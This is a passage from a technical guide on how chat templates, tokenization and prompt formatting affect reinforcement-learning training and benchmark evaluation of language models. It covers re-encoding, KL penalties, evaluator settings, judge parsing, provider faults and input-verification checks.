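If P(ba) is 0.3, P(bb) is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, the logarithm falls by 0.1, and ba goes from 3 times as likely as bb to about 2.7 times. In the second policy, the ratio depends only on the row for the letter after b. The sample ab never uses that row, so the ratio stays at 3 whatever weights the trainer chooses, and the two policies can agree only if neither changes.

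The exception is when ba and bb are equally likely, because the ratio then stays the same in both policies. The proof also assumes that each tokenization has its own table. In a neural network, the two tokenizations share most of their weights, so the result shows why reweighting may fail but doesn't prove that it must.

### How often this happens, and what it costs

The splits in these experiments were far more frequent than in practice. Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 responses in each of twelve combinations of model and task, decoded them and encoded them again. The worst case was Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with a chat template, where 5.2 percent of responses changed. For the other three models, the rate never exceeded 0.4 percent.

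Even a response that changed usually differed in only two or three tokens. At most 0.08 percent of all tokens changed in any setting, whereas the smallest share in the experiments was 3 percent. The changes also went in a different direction from those in the experiments. In 201 of the 274 changed stretches, re-encoding merged tokens that the policy had sampled separately, and in only 8 did it split a token. The experiments could not test merges at the same rates as splits because too few merges were available.

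Dong and Qin also tested whether the changes affect the final result. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same fixed set of GSM8K responses, in the same order. One copy used the sampled tokens, and the other used a version with 10 percent of them split. They ran this comparison with 18 random seeds, and the copy trained on sampled tokens finished ahead in 14 of the 18 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

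The number of wins suggests a real disadvantage from splitting, but the average lead is uncertain and could be zero. Dong and Qin's preregistered analysis gives a clearer result, a lead of 2.9 points with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6, but it excludes pairs in which the copy trained on sampled tokens scored below 10 percent. This rule removed two pairs, both won by the other copy. Dong and Qin therefore put more weight on the result for all 18 pairs, which is the better choice because the rule depends on only one copy's score.

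The scores of small models trained this way also vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to re-encoding. In 16 control pairs, both copies used the sampled tokens and differed only in the order of the data. The differences between their final scores had a standard deviation of 9.9 points, so a single pair of training runs can't show whether re-encoding helped or hurt.

Changed splits alone are unlikely to explain a large drop in performance. With 10 percent of tokens affected, more than a hundred times the highest rate in practice, the average drop was too small to measure reliably. However, the policies in this test did not generate new responses as they learned, so an effect could still build up over a normal run. The test also did not cover rewritten tool calls or deleted reasoning, which can change many more tokens. Those are a stronger reason to keep the sampled IDs, which takes little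 extra work if the inference server returns them.

### The KL penalty needs a shared tokenizer

The KL penalty also depends on exact token IDs. For each sampled token, a common version computes

log π(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) − log π_ref(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

To compute the penalty by subtracting log-probabilities, the policy and the reference must each give a probability for the same token after the same earlier tokens. This may be impossible if their vocabularies differ. For example, if the policy writes "having" as two tokens and the reference has a single token for the word, the policy has two log-probabilities and the reference has one. Passing the policy's IDs to the reference would give a meaningless penalty, because the same IDs stand for different text in the reference's vocabulary. Dong and Qin make a related point about importance weights, which also compare two probabilities for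 each token and so need one shared token sequence.

A program can compare the two models on whole responses instead. It encodes the text separately for each model, adds up each model's log-probabilities and subtracts one total from the other. This gives one penalty per response, but can't show which tokens caused it. It is also approximate, because each total covers only one way of splitting the text into tokens. Earlier work that Dong and Qin review found that counting the other splits usually changes the log-likelihood by less than half a percent. For a response with a log-probability of −400, half a percent is 2, which may be as large as the difference the penalty should detect.

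Most pipelines avoid this mismatch because their reference model is the policy's own starting version, so both models can receive the same token IDs from the buffer. The mismatch returns if the pipeline re-encodes the text for the reference model.

A policy and its reference model can assign different probabilities to the same tokens even when they share a tokenizer. T1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many subnetworks. During training, T1 reuses the subnetworks that were active when the policy sampled the token, but the reference model may route the same token through different ones. The penalty for diverging from the reference would therefore be above zero before training had changed the policy, so Yang and colleagues turned it off.

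## Choosing the template and system prompt for an evaluation

The evaluator that scores the policy after training builds its prompts separately from the trainer. The tester has to decide whether to apply a chat template, which system prompt to send, how to present worked examples, how to start and stop the reply, and which part of the reply to grade. Any of these decisions can change the score, even when the policy is the same.

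lm-evaluation-harness' *CLI Reference* documents a program that runs standard benchmarks with the command `lm-eval`. The settings below control most of the formatting. lm-evaluation-harness' *entry points* gives the same defaults for people who call the program from Python.

| lm-eval setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `apply_chat_template` | Off | Whether prompts go into the model's chat template, or into a template that the tester names |
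| `system_instruction` | None | A system message from the tester |
| `fewshot_as_multiturn` | On when the template is on | Whether worked examples become separate turns |
| `gen_prefix` | Depends on the task | Text that starts the reply |
| `gen_kwargs` | Depends on the task | Stop strings, temperature and similar settings |

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains that a task in Inspect, its evaluation program, combines a dataset, a solver that queries the model, and a scorer. UK AISI's *Model Providers* lists what the solver can query, from OpenAI's API to a local copy of vLLM. Inspect works with messages, which the software behind the provider usually renders as text, so choosing a provider often means choosing a template too.

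### Template on or off

With the template off, the model gets plain text to continue. This suits a base model, which has learned only to continue text. It also keeps scores comparable with older published ones. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of preference training, runs most of its standard benchmarks as plain text for that reason. The exception is IFEval, a test of instruction following, which it runs with each model's stored template, so a single set of results can mix two formats.

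In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) found that chat models scored lower with a template than without one, even though the template is their native format. They gave six models the same 200 math problems both ways, keeping the wording of the prompt fixed.

| Model | With the template | As plain text | Net loss, in problems |
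|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 7.0% | 22.5% | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.0% | 22.0% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 44.0% | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 40.0% | 78 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2.5% | 20.5% | 36 |

For the first three models in the table, the template version also added a system message, so the test changed two things at once.

The prompt probably explains much of the loss. It asked for only a boxed answer, showed "What is 1+1?" as a worked example and ended with "Answer:". As with the robot rewards, a chat template separates these words from the reply, so the model may start with an explanation. The 50-token limit would then cut off the reply before the answer.

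Westerhoff and colleagues got a different result in a separate test with a prompt written for chat, which presented the worked example as an earlier exchange with the boxed 2 as the assistant's reply. Qwen3-32B scored 51.4 percent with this prompt and the template, against 34.8 percent with the plain-text prompt. LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 18.8 percent against 19.2, so its large loss almost disappeared. Qwen3-8B still did slightly worse with the template, at 30.0 percent against 33.7. The two prompts apparently also went through different graders, so the small differences mean little.

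*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses models' replies to predict whether two models are related, for example because one is a fine-tuned version of the other. The paper reports that removing the template improved the accuracy of these predictions by 1 to 3 percentage points. The test set held about 33 pairs of models, so one pair is worth about 3 points, and accuracy varied by about 5 points between random seeds. Plain text may make chat models and base models easier to compare, but the experiment doesn't show whether models answer questions better without the template.

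Neither study supports a general rule, because the effect depends on how well the task's wording and length limit fit the template. A policy that people will use through chat should normally be evaluated with the template on and a task written for chat. Plain text is better for a base model.

When the right choice is unclear, testers can run both formats. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) did so for 30 models, using three and a half hours of computing per format. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, reports the higher of the two scores for each model and task. This avoids penalizing a model for its format, but reporting both scores is safer, because the higher of two noisy scores is too high on average and two models in the same column may have used different formats.

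### Whose template

By default, `apply_chat_template` uses the template stored with the model's tokenizer. For a newly trained policy, the tester should check that this template is the one used in training, because training libraries sometimes replace it, as TRL does for Qwen3. Using the same template for every model in a comparison can be unfair, because some of the models may have been trained with a different one.

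Even the right template can't fix a task written for plain text. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticizes lm-eval's chat version of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, for keeping the phrase "Let's think step by step" from the plain-text prompt. Qwen3 should reason inside its think tags, but the task's format prevents this. Gaperon's developers met a similar problem and wrote their own chat versions of several tasks.

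Templates also affect multiple-choice tasks in which the model writes nothing. For these, lm-eval computes the probability of each answer as a continuation of the prompt and picks the most likely one. In plain text, a space separates "Answer:" from the answer. With a template, the answer comes directly after the assistant's header, so lm-eval removes the space, according to its guide to chat templates. Anyone writing a similar program has to do the same, because " blue" and "blue" are different tokens in most vocabularies.

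### Which system prompt

Even if `system_instruction` is empty, the model can still get a system prompt, because the template can insert its own. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates two model families, Dream and LLaDA, with each tokenizer's own template. Dream's template adds "You are a helpful assistant.", while LLaDA's adds no system message.

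This doesn't affect their main result, because they compare each model with a modified version of itself. But anyone who used the same setup to rank Dream against LLaDA would be comparing a model with a system prompt to one without. Giving both models the same explicit system message would make the text equal, though it might suit one model better. Keeping each model's default tests it the way its developers expect people to use it. Either choice is reasonable if the tester reports it.

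*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared system prompts on IFEval++, an extended version of IFEval. Changing the system prompt notably affected the results, and the default prompt tended to give the best ones. A prompt that urged the model to follow instructions better did not help. This supports keeping the default system prompt when a model has one, at least for tests of instruction following.

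The effect can be much larger when the system prompt helps set the answer's format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. Nearly every answer had the required format with a system prompt, but almost none did when the model had neither a system prompt nor worked examples. Adding examples reduced the failures, but the model's predictions then shifted with the number of examples. A low score without the system prompt would therefore be a poor measure of how well the model classifies comments.

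System prompts can also add information about the task. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) compared a basic system prompt for writing code with increasingly detailed ones. For one model, which the study calls GPT-20B, the differences were not statistically significant. Elsewhere, the detailed prompts multiplied the odds of correct code by 2.17 to 5.38. The largest increase would raise a pass rate of 20 percent to 57 percent. These prompts contained much more guidance than a typical default, so the results don't show what one sentence about a helpful assistant would do.

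Implementations of the same benchmark may use different system prompts. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares several implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. One sets no system message and samples at a temperature of 1.0, while another uses "You are a helpful assistant." and a temperature of 0.5. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few questions, a single run scoring near 77 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so a tester would need repeated runs to detect a small effect.

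Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how an inserted date affects benchmark scores. The date probably matters most for questions about recent events or a person's age. A tester can keep it from causing score differences between runs by using the same date in all of them.

### Worked examples and prefilled replies

Many benchmarks use few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved problems before the real one. With the template on, lm-eval turns each example into a user turn with the question and an assistant turn with the answer. This shows a chat model what its replies should look like. Setting `fewshot_as_multiturn` to false puts all the examples in one user message instead. That keeps the text closer to the plain-text version, but the model has to infer that the examples show how it should reply.

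Few-shot examples formatted as separate turns can also teach a reasoning model to skip its reasoning. If every earlier assistant turn contains only a letter such as "B", the model may answer with just a letter too. Writing reasoning into the examples may not help, because some templates delete it from earlier turns. A clear instruction with no examples may work better for these models.

A tester can also write the start of the reply, a method called prefilling. In lm-eval, `gen_prefix` adds the text after the assistant's header. In the Transformers library, the setting is `continue_final_message`. Hugging Face warns that combining it with a generation prompt causes an error, because the generation prompt starts a new message instead of continuing the last one.

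Westerhoff and colleagues tested prefilling with the chat template applied and the request otherwise unchanged. Without prefilling, 91.2 percent of Qwen3-8B's replies contained no boxed answer, and the model scored 5.1 percent. Prefilling produced a boxed answer in every reply and raised the score to 31.6 percent. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 31.2 to 48.8 percent, and LLaMA-3.2-3B's from 16.0 to 19.3 percent.

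Prefilling an answer forces the model to answer before it reasons, so the score measures a different ability. This may suit a quick test of knowledge but is a poor choice for a reasoning model. Zhong and colleagues instead prefill an opening reasoning tag on math tasks and nothing on programming tasks.

Prefilled text is part of the prompt, so the model's output doesn't include it. If the prefill opens a box or a tag, the grader has to add that opening back to the output before searching for the complete pattern. Leaving it out causes the same fault as the missing think tag in the Open-R1 case.

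### Where the reply stops and what counts as the answer

A plain-text evaluation needs stop strings, because a model that continues a list of questions may answer one and then invent the next. Two newlines are a common choice, but if the tester keeps that string after turning on the chat template, it can cut off a reply after the first paragraph. With the template on, generation should stop at the policy's end marker or at a generous length limit.

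The length limit can matter more than the template. Westerhoff and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on 500 plain-text problems at each of five difficulty levels and changed only the maximum number of tokens. Each cell gives accuracy, followed in brackets by the share of replies without a boxed answer.

| Token limit | Easiest level | Second-hardest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63.2% (8.0%) | 16.6% (58.6%) | 5.6% (75.2%) |
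| 512 | 71.4% (0.4%) | 57.6% (16.0%) | 15.4% (61.6%) |
| 1,024 | 71.6% (0.0%) | 70.6% (2.6%) | 37.0% (34.6%) |

With a 1,024-token limit on replies, the model solves the second-hardest problems almost as often as the easiest, but with a 50-token limit they look far beyond its ability. Even the 1,024-token limit affects the hardest level, where a third of the replies have no boxed answer. Testers should therefore report how many replies reached the limit alongside accuracy.

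The grader then has to find the answer in the reply. Taking the last box works if the model corrects itself along the way. But when Westerhoff and colleagues put a worked example in the plain-text prompt, a model could answer and then invent another problem with an incomplete box, which a search for the last box would pick up. They therefore cut the reply after its first complete box. A reasoning model may leave an abandoned answer inside its think tags, so it is usually better to grade only the text after the closing tag. If that tag is missing, the reply has no final answer to grade.

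*dQwen3.5* (2026) shows how much such choices can change published results. It evaluated several existing models with one fixed setup and compared the scores with those the models' developers had reported. Across 18 comparisons, the median difference was about two points. But Dream-7B scored 44.5 percent on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with the 57.9 percent its developers reported, and another model differed by about 13 points on a similar test. The paper attributes both gaps to different generation or post-processing choices. A fixed setup makes the comparison consistent, but it can put a model at a disadvantage if its answers can't be read correctly without the developers' setup.

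### Formatting for a judge model

The evaluation program formats the request to a judge model with the judge's own template and turns the generation prompt on. It first has to remove the policy's template markers from the reply, as it does for a reward model. If the policy and judge belong to the same model family, a leftover end marker would close the judge's user turn in the middle of the material to be graded.

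The tester must also decide whether to show the judge the policy's reasoning. Including it by accident can hurt a policy whose reasoning contains mistakes that the final answer corrects, or help one whose long argument raises the judge's score. The comparison is unfair if the evaluation program omits one policy's reasoning because it is in a separate field but includes another's because it is inside the reply.

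Inspect includes a ready-made judge, the scorer `model_graded_qa`. UK AISI's example for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, calls this scorer without arguments, so it uses the default judge model, instructions and pattern for reading the verdict. The tester should record these defaults along with the score.

Some of a judge's verdicts will be unreadable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sent 55,536 requests to each of two hosted judges, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each request they asked for a rating and allowed eight tokens of output, and the program accepted only a single digit.

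| Outcome | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Readable digit | 54,783 | 55,233 |
| Reached the token limit | 752 | 233 |
| Refusal | 0 | 70 |
| Other unreadable output | 1 | 0 |

Haiku failed on 1.4 percent of requests and Sonnet on 0.5 percent. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recorded the cause of each failure. They made ten requests per response and averaged the readable ratings, and dropped two prompts from the selection analysis because each had a response with no readable rating.

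Counting each failure as zero would have mixed failures with quality scores in one average. On a scale from 1 to 5, a failure rate of 1.4 percent would lower an average of 4 by only about 0.05. But failures may cluster, as all 70 refusals did in one dataset, and a policy that writes about sensitive subjects could lose far more than one that avoids them. Dropping failures can instead inflate a policy's average by removing its worst replies. Testers should report the failure rate for each policy separately.

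The program can avoid parsing the judge's output by computing an average rating from the probabilities of the five digits. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this method with three open judges and also checked how much of the total probability the digits received. On HelpSteer, Llama-3.1-8B gave the digits less than 90 percent of the probability for 8.2 percent of responses, and for 23.9 percent when they paired the responses with the wrong prompts. Unusual input can therefore make a judge's rating less reliable even though the program still returns a number.

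### Hosted models and the case of Kimi K2

With a hosted model, the tester sends messages to a provider and usually can't see the formatted prompt or its token IDs. lm-eval also can't run multiple-choice tasks that depend on answer probabilities through a chat interface, so a hosted model may need a version of the task in which it writes its answer. The resulting score isn't directly comparable with that of a local model scored on answer probabilities.

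Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much the provider's formatting can matter. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the results with Moonshot's own API. One measure, called trigger similarity, is the F1 score for whether the model calls a tool on the same requests:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

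Precision is the share of the provider's tool calls that also occur with the official API, and recall is the share of the official API's calls that the provider reproduces. Schema accuracy is the share of the provider's calls whose arguments have the required structure.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when a developer ran this test with the vLLM software.

| | Moonshot's API | vLLM before the fixes | vLLM after the fixes |
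|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Schema accuracy | 100% | 88% | 76% |

The developer found three faults:

- The generation prompt was missing. vLLM passes a setting to the template function only if the function explicitly declares it, and Kimi's function did not declare `add_generation_prompt`. vLLM therefore dropped the setting without an error, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a reply. Fixing this solved most of the failures.

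- Empty messages contained stray text. vLLM converted an empty string into a list with one empty text item, and Kimi's template wrote out the list's code in the prompt.

- Some tool calls had the wrong kind of identifier. The model expects names such as "functions.search:2". When the conversation history contained identifiers in another form, the model sometimes imitated them, and vLLM's parser discarded the call. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming old identifiers before the model sees them.

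The last fault means that copying the published template isn't always enough, because the maker's server may also change the messages before rendering them.

Schema accuracy alone would have made the repair look harmful. It fell from 88 to 76 percent while the number of valid calls more than quadrupled, because the broken version rarely called a tool. After the fixes, trigger similarity was 83.6 percent, close to the 84 percent that Moonshot's own API averages when compared with itself, so the repaired version called tools at about the right times. Most of the remaining errors came from the model calling tools that the request did not offer, which Moonshot's API prevents by restricting the tokens the model can generate.

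In November 2025, Moonshot published results for the same model at other providers, where schema accuracy ranged from 72 to 100 percent. Five deployments scored about 72 or 73 percent, close to the 76 percent of vLLM's repaired version, which suggests that they also lacked this restriction. Groq had perfect schema accuracy, but its trigger similarity was 69.5 percent, below Moonshot's threshold of 80. Nebius had a trigger similarity of only 50.6 percent and made about half as many tool calls as the official API.

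These figures show that providers differ, but not why. In a later post about a broader set of tests, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Kimi traced many reports of unusual benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. Its API now enforces the temperature in reasoning mode and checks that users send the model's earlier reasoning back. A tester who finds a gap between providers should therefore compare their sampling settings before blaming the template.

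### gpt-oss and the Harmony format

OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on the Harmony format, which most developers never see because the provider converts their messages to it. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) warns that a faulty conversion will at least make tool calls worse and can cause further errors as the model continues.

The models can also call tools in the middle of their reasoning, so the evaluator has to return that reasoning to them along with the tool's result. Some chat interfaces name the field that carries it `reasoning` and others `reasoning_content`. An evaluator that looks for the wrong name drops the reasoning without an error, and the model has to continue from the tool result without its earlier plan.

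OpenAI offers providers a test of tool calls. A correct implementation should produce no invalid requests, and both success rates should be above 90 percent. Kundel also recommends running full benchmarks and comparing the results with OpenAI's, because the test doesn't measure accuracy.

Scores for gpt-oss-120b differed between providers soon after its release. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes how the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics competition 32 times with each provider. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* (Durner) reports that Amazon's service scored 6.3 points below the leading provider on GPQA-Diamond and about 10 percent below it on the mathematics test, although later scores were higher. Neither comparison separates Harmony errors from differences in hardware, number precision or sampling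 settings, so the size of the format's effect is unknown.

Faults at a provider can also look like bad answers from the model. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* lists faults the hosting company found when it launched Kimi K2.5. One inserted the word "none" into prompts, which disrupted the model's responses. Another returned empty replies with a success code when the servers were overloaded, so programs did not retry. If an evaluator grades these empty replies as wrong answers, the model's score will be lower because the servers were busy.

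## Checking that every component receives the intended input

Most of the faults described so far are visible in the token IDs, so a developer can find them before starting a long job. The quickest checks need only a tokenizer and take seconds. Others load a model, and the slowest runs a whole benchmark. It makes sense to start with the quickest, because a poor benchmark score can have many more causes than a wrong token ID, which usually has one.

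### Printing the exact input

A program should print each component's input right before the forward pass, the computation that turns token IDs into an output, because the input can still change before then. hamel.dev recommends decoding the IDs at that point. In its example, the training data contained the IDs 6504, 13, 32001, but the server's input contained only 6504, 32001 because the newline, 13, was missing. A missing newline is hard to see, so the program should print newlines and spaces as visible symbols.

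About five examples are enough for this check. For each example, the developer should save the token IDs and attention mask that the policy, trainer, reward model and evaluator each received, along with the decoded string, including special tokens. The policy and trainer should have identical token IDs. The reward model and evaluator will usually have different ones, but their decoded strings should contain the same question and answer.

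Simple counts already catch several faults. For the finished exchange about 2+2 from the first section, the official templates give these values:

| | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 40 | 20 |
| Start markers | 0 | 1 |
| End-of-turn markers | 3 | 2 |
| Last real token | 198, a newline | 128009, the end-of-turn marker |

These counts would reveal a doubled start marker in the Llama input or a missing final newline in the Qwen input.

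The program should use the attention mask to find the last real token. Some tokenizers pad with the end marker, so a row can end in that marker's ID even when the conversation has lost its own end marker.

Tokenizer settings can change when someone upgrades a library. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for AI research agents, includes a task in which a Llama 2 model, after an upgrade, answers a question about the capital of France with "France France France..." Padding had moved from the right to the left, the end marker had become the padding token, and a setting called `legacy` had changed from true to false. The task's answer key lists the padding token as the cause. Comparing the old and new settings files reveals all three changes without running the model.

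### Comparing the input with the official rendering

A program should compare the strings, because a person reading decoded text can overlook a single space. *Verification & correctness*, from the documentation of the template library Chat Bricks, describes two tests. The first renders the same messages with the library and with the model's official template, and requires the two strings to match byte for byte. The second encodes the official string without adding special tokens and requires the token IDs to match the library's.

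The second test is necessary because identical strings can have different token IDs. In an example from *When Reasoning Models Break Tokenization*, a tool result in Qwen's format becomes 20 tokens when encoded whole but 22 when its parts are encoded separately, because pairs of neighbouring newlines no longer merge.

Comparing token counts catches fewer mismatches than comparing token IDs. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, describes a local test setup for a coding agent that has to reproduce the prompts of a competition's official scorer. Its eight checks cover the template, message roles, tool descriptions, sampling settings and similar details. To test them, Nguyen introduced 85 faults in four scripted conversations, which gave 325 runs where the fault applied. The intended check caught the fault in 317 runs. In the other eight, the template had changed but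 the prompt's length had not, and the check had only token counts to compare. The check caught 13 of 21 template changes when it used counts and all 24 when it used token IDs.

The official rendering has to come from the exact model in use. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) found that the generation prompt had 10 tokens in the two smaller sizes of one model family and 14 in the two larger ones. For a reward model, the best reference is the sample code its developers published, since its native format may differ from the base model's. Input that matches the official template can still be wrong, because the template itself may contain errors, such as the stray spaces in the Llama 3.2 vision template.

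The trainer's loss mask needs its own check. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) recommends stopping the program unless the mask is as long as the token sequence, contains only zeros and ones, and has at least one 1. A mask can pass all three tests and still be shifted by a token. Decoding only the tokens marked 1 reveals this, because the text should contain everything the policy wrote and nothing from the user or a tool.

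### Conversations that exercise the template

A single question and answer uses only a small part of a template. A handful of short conversations covers most of the rest.

| Test conversation | What to check in the decoded input |
|---|---|
| One user message, no system message | Whether the template adds a default system prompt or a date |
| A system message and a user message | The system message appears once, and the default doesn't appear |
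| Two or three exchanges | Every turn appears once, in order, with the right role |
| A tool call and its result | The arguments are unchanged, and the result has the role the model expects |
| Reasoning in an earlier turn and in the last one | The template keeps or removes each block as intended |
| A truncated reply | Whether the template closes the turn, and what happens to unfinished reasoning |
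| A reply just over the length limit | Which end of the text the program cuts |

Testing with a conversation of several exchanges exposes a program that renders each message separately. With Qwen2.5, such a program adds the default system prompt before every user message.

For a truncated reply, the developer has to decide what the correct input is before running the test. The library in Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026) adds the missing end marker before the next turn and leaves it out of the loss. With this library, the next prompt should contain the sampled tokens followed by one added end marker.

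Nguyen's first setup had a fault that affected only conversations with tools. The served model's name contained "gemma4", so the agent framework labeled tool results with the role "tool_responses" instead of "tool". The agent kept running and solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks in two runs, compared with 4 and 4 on the competition's platform, so the problem wasn't apparent from the scores. But when Nguyen rebuilt 114 prompts from the logs, the token counts matched the server's for 106 prompts with the wrong role and for none with the right one.

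A second possible fault involves the field that holds the model's reasoning, which some gpt-oss interfaces call `reasoning` and others call `reasoning_content`. Nguyen's server read `reasoning` and the framework wrote `reasoning_content`, while the competition's software filled in both. When Nguyen removed `reasoning` as a test, all 55 blocks of earlier reasoning disappeared from the prompts.

### Testing the models' behavior

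Even when the token IDs are correct, a program can read the score from the wrong position or the wrong output, so the next tests run the models.

1. Score the same input twice. The result should not change. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scoring a sequence twice with the same training software gave a difference of exactly zero. If the scores do differ, the size of the difference sets a minimum for what later tests can detect.

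2. Run the example that the reward model's developers published. Skywork's pair of answers to an arithmetic problem is useful for this. A difference of a few hundredths from the published scores is probably rounding, but a difference of several points needs an explanation.

3. Score obviously good and obviously wrong replies. One easy method is the wrong-prompt test from *Poolwise*. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski added a useful control by replacing every answer with the same polite sentence. The original question then won only 19 to 21 percent of the time, no better than guessing, so the earlier preference depended on the answers. Some test pairs should differ only in their last sentence, because truncation would give both the same score.

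4. Put information in one place and test whether it affects the score. If the system message requires French, a French reply should score higher than the same reply without that instruction. A detail from an early turn can test the conversation history in the same way.

5. Remove the end marker on purpose, since the earlier marker test found a much larger effect for it than for the start marker. If the score stays exactly the same, the marker was probably missing already, or the code changed a copy that the model never reads.

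6. Give the grader a correct answer and an empty one. Nguyen did this for 580 coding tasks. The reference solution passed every time, but the empty solution also passed on one task, which Nguyen removed.

7. Compare one prompt's output before and after the trainer sends new weights to the inference server. Verma includes this in a list of seven quick checks, together with saving and reloading a small checkpoint. It catches a server that still uses old weights, a fault that can look like a formatting problem.

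The most resource-intensive test is to reproduce a published score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this for seven reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference accuracy, and its successor, RewardBench 2. In twelve comparisons, their scores were within 1.0 point of the published ones, with a median difference of 0.35. Both scores come from the same questions, so differences should come only from the software, the hardware or the input, and the usual sampling error is not the right tolerance.

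ArmoRM was harder to reproduce. It predicts several qualities of a response and combines them into one score, which its published results use. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came within 1.2 points of the published RewardBench result but fell 4.8 points short on RewardBench 2, and they don't identify the cause. Testing only on RewardBench would have missed the problem, so it is better to reproduce results on two benchmarks. Their main analyses use ArmoRM's helpfulness score instead of the combined one, and neither comparison tests the helpfulness score directly.

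A matching benchmark score also doesn't rule out a score shift that differs between prompts, so it is better to compare individual scores when the developers have published them.

### A RewardBench result that changed with batch size

Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a fault that at first seemed to be in the benchmark program. A user scored one reward model three times on the same data, changing only the batch size, which is the number of conversations the program processes together. Accuracy was 0.429 with a batch size of 1, 0.476 with 2 and 0.480 with 3.

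The program's maintainers found several possible causes, most of them outside their own code:

- Broken batching. Five copies of one input should get the same score. A model based on GPT-NeoX gave −1.1133 five times, but a model based on DeBERTa gave scores from −1.98 to −2.74. The software gave no warning. The user's model was not based on DeBERTa, so this can't explain the original numbers.

- Truncation. With another reward model, the tokenizer cut long inputs from the right and removed the end marker. Two of the five printed rows ended in ordinary tokens. Those rows also began with two start markers, a fault that the post doesn't discuss.

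- A wrong number of outputs. The standard software class produces one number per category, and many published reward models have more than one category when they should have one.

- A wrong chat template. The user's command selected one called `raw`.

- Numerical noise. Computers round intermediate results, and a different batch size can change the rounding. Higher precision reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

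The maintainers then turned off truncation and moved the padding to the left, which puts the last real token in the final position of every row. The table gives accuracy on 985 pairs.

| Setup | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 5 | Batch 20 | Mean score of preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's report, wrong template | 42.9% | 47.6% | 48.0% | – | – | – |
| Maintainers' run, wrong template | 43.1% | – | – | 47.7% | – | 2.64 |
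| Wrong template, after both changes | 46.6% | 47.8% | 47.9% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 2.67 to 2.68 |
| Correct template, after both changes | 45.2% | – | 46.0% | 45.6% | 46.1% | 3.61 |

The two changes reduced the gap between batch sizes 1 and 5 from 4.6 points to 0.1, although other batch sizes still differed by up to 1.4 points. The maintainers made both changes together, so it is unclear which one mattered.

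The last column helps separate the template fault from noise. Correcting the template raised the mean score by 0.93, while changing the batch size moved it by at most 0.01 within any row. Correcting the template also lowered accuracy slightly, by less than 2 points. This model was trained to score harm, so its accuracy on general preferences was near chance and a poor guide to the correct format.

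The figures don't support Interconnects' suggestion that models with a larger average gap between good and bad responses are less sensitive to noise. Accuracy varied by 0.9 points for the user's model with the correct template, by 1.0 for a model with an average gap of 0.82, and by 1.1 for one with a gap of 2.64. The post's estimate of 1 to 3 percent unavoidable error therefore seems a safer guide than the size of the gap.

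A developer whose scores change with batch size should first compare the token IDs at two batch sizes, ignoring padding. If the IDs differ, the cause is in the input. If they match, the developer can test the batching by scoring five identical rows together, which should all get the same score. If they do, the developer can score one response alone and then beside a much longer one, which adds padding. A large change in the score suggests a problem with the attention mask or the scored position, while a small change that shrinks at higher precision is probably due to rounding.

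Rounding effects can be small. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reran three reward models on different hardware and at higher precision, the new scores had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the old ones. Correlation ignores a constant shift, so the developer should compare the means too.

The policy's log-probabilities need a looser standard than its token IDs. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the software that samples from Qwen3-8B with the software that trains it. With the same weights and tokens, the two gave different probabilities, and sometimes a different most likely token. So if the token IDs match, a difference in log-probabilities is not evidence of a format fault.

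### Automatic guards

Manual checks cover the setup on the day someone runs them. Software can repeat them after every change or during training.

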